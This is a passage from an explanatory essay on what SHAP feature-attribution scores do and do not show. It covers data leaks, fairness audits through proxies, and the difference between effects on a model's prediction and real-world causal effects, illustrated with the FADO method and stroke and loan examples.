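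One way to justify an interpretation is to list the properties that any measure of a concept should have and prove that only one formula has them. Shapley's theorem provides such a proof only after someone has chosen a value function, and Raskutti and colleagues note that this choice determines what a score of zero means. For example, an analyst could let v(S) be the accuracy of the best model that uses only the features in S. A feature can then get a nonzero Shapley value even if the best model without it is just as accurate, because it still improves accuracy when added to subsets that lack the features it duplicates.

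Attribution methods can disagree even when some of them have a clear interpretation. In a linear model, for example, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times the feature's distance from its average. That definition is clear, but it's unclear what calling the value "importance" means.

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) argue that an explanation doesn't have to be causal, but it has to answer a stated question. They recommend specifying what the explanation is about, which factors it refers to, and how the two are connected. For a stroke model, the explanation could be about the predicted risk or about actual strokes. It could refer to the number in the blood pressure field or to the patient's blood pressure. The connection could be causal or only an association. Freiesleben and König consider causal explanations more desirable but harder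 to establish.

### When a simplification deceives

Any short explanation of a complicated model leaves things out. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, asks when this is acceptable, using two cases from science. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this makes almost no difference to the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution in which nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. This saved computing time but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the simplification was later dropped.

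According to Sullivan, a good simplification distorts only what makes no difference to the question, so the same explanation can be acceptable for one purpose and deceptive for another. In the earlier loan example, a raise also increases an applicant's savings. An explanation of the bank's formula can leave this effect out because the formula doesn't include it. For the applicant, the omission is serious, because they would be advised to aim for a larger raise than necessary.

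Useful advice can also be a deceptive account of a decision. If an applicant was rejected mainly because of gender, practical advice would leave that out and mention only things the applicant can change.

Sullivan suggests testing an explanation by removing the features it treats as irrelevant and checking that the model still makes the same decision. SHAP explanations can fail this test, because a feature whose effects cancel out can score zero and still change the output.

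### Tasks that need only the input effect

Many decisions don't require knowing what would change the outcome. In the simulated kidney data, an insulin prescription was a good reason to test someone's kidneys, even though stopping the insulin would not have protected the kidneys. Some decisions may not need an explanation at all. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want experts to check predictions against real outcomes instead of relying on explanations to build trust, though they accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

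A leak is a column containing information about the outcome that wouldn't be available when the model makes its prediction. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) planted a leak in data from a real marketing experiment, in which a company emailed a random selection of customers and recorded who visited its website. The planted column was the outcome plus noise. A model trained on these data had an AUROC of 0.998, and SHAP ranked the leak first, which is what a developer looking for the fault needs to know.

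Methods that estimate causal effects did worse at their own task. FADO, a neural network that estimates the real-world effect of every column, and DR-Learner, an established method, both estimated the leak's effect at about one standard deviation of the outcome. The true effect is zero, because the leak is a copy of the outcome and changing it doesn't make anyone visit a website.

However, SHAP can't distinguish a leak from a legitimate strong predictor. To tell them apart, the developer has to know when each value was recorded, which isn't quite the same as knowing what causes what. A fever is an effect of an infection, but a diagnostic model can legitimately use it because a nurse can measure it before the diagnosis.

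An auditor can check whether a lender's model uses gender by changing the gender field and running the model again. This is more reliable than looking for a SHAP score of zero. But a model that doesn't use gender can still treat men and women differently through a proxy for gender.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with an unbroken work record and rejects everyone else. Half of the applicants are women, and 80% of men but only 50% of women have an unbroken record. Changing the gender field never changes a decision, so gender's marginal Shapley value is zero. But for a woman with a gap in her record, gender's conditional Shapley value is −0.075, because women are approved less often on average.

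Neither score measures fairness well. Bordt and colleagues advise using statistics designed for that purpose, and here comparing the approval rates, 80% and 50%, shows the gap. Going further requires causal knowledge. To establish that being a woman leads to rejection, the auditor has to know whether gender affects people's work records. The lender's justification for using those records may depend on whether employment gaps make repayment harder.

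A doctor may notice that a model gives older patients a lower risk of kidney disease. An analyst can start by comparing disease rates among older and younger patients in the training data. If older patients do have lower rates, the model has probably learned a real pattern and not a coding error. But the pattern may come from how the hospital admits patients, as in the kidney simulation, so deciding where else to use the model requires some understanding of how patients got into the data.

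### One sentence at three strengths

Suppose a paper shows a SHAP chart for a stroke model and comments, "High blood pressure was a key driver of stroke risk." The chart by itself supports only a statement such as "Blood pressure had the largest average absolute SHAP value." The sentence could also be making any of three causal claims, shown here with invented figures:

| Claim | Rewritten sentence | What would license it |
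|---|---|---|
| Input effect | "Entering a blood pressure of 140 instead of 160, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers the predicted risk by 4 percentage points on average." | Running the model twice for each patient |
| Real-world effect on the prediction | "When this drug lowers patients' blood pressure from 160 to 140, their predicted risk falls by 5 points on average." | A causal model of how the drug changes all the inputs, or a randomized trial that measures them |
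| Real-world effect on the outcome | "When this drug lowers patients' blood pressure from 160 to 140, 2 fewer patients in 100 have a stroke." | A randomized trial that counts strokes, or observational data with a valid adjustment set |

All three figures can be correct. The drug might also improve another input, which would explain why the prediction falls by 5 points instead of 4. The effect on actual strokes could be smaller because high blood pressure is partly a sign of other problems that the drug doesn't treat.

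The original sentence could also mean only that people with high blood pressure have more strokes. The researchers can support that claim by comparing stroke rates directly, without SHAP.

Sarpong and Commey warn against several similar sentences from published papers, including the claim that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score. This is wrong for the hospital's risk score, where age had a score of 3 but one more year adds only 0.3. Sarpong and Commey think such claims need strong assumptions about how the data arose. Claims about the world do, but this one is about the model's prediction, so anyone with the model can check it.

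### What each remedy asks of the practitioner

| Remedy | What the practitioner has to supply | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Careful wording | A decision about which effect to claim | Readers may still draw a stronger conclusion |
| Reporting checklist | Details of the model, the method and the tests | A complete report may say nothing about real-world effects |
| Warning | A clear note where readers will see it | Readers still don't know what would change the outcome |
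| Separate causal study | An experiment, or a causal graph and data on confounders | It usually covers only one or a few features |

Careful wording takes the least effort, but authors have to use it in the abstract and conclusion too. A warning reduced unjustified advice in the experiment about Tom's salary, though under favorable conditions.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist on which authors would report, among other things, the output they are explaining, the value function, the reference data, the approximation error and the method's known weaknesses. This would settle many disputes about what a score means. In their example of a credit-risk model, the completed checklist includes the number of reference cases SHAP used (1,000) and the correlation between income and the debt-to-income ratio (0.71), but not whether a higher income would make a borrower less likely to default.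 Authors could report causal misreading as a weakness under the last item, but the example omits it. A separate item for the effect that authors claim and their evidence for it would make the omission easier to notice.

A causal study requires much more, and FADO is meant to reduce those requirements. Flaxman and colleagues trained it on artificial datasets from known causal models to estimate the effect of every feature from a table of data alone. In tests on new artificial datasets with hidden confounders, its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with the true effects, compared with 0.48 for SHAP.

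In another test, on 124 real randomized trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' own results. Randomization already removes confounding, so the test doesn't show whether FADO can handle confounding in real data.

FADO doesn't ask the user for a causal graph, but it still relies on causal assumptions, which come from its training data. Suppose two normally distributed variables, X and Y, have a correlation of 0.6, and either could cause the other. If X causes Y, raising X from one standard deviation below its average to one above raises Y by 1.2 standard deviations. If Y causes X, the same change has no effect on Y. The data would look the same in both cases. If both were equally common in training, the ideal version of FADO would output 0.6, which is wrong in either case, and more data wouldn't help.

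Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge this limit and consider FADO's ranking of features more reliable than its effect sizes. The ranking could help a hospital choose which treatment to study first, but the hospital would still need the study to learn how much the treatment helps.
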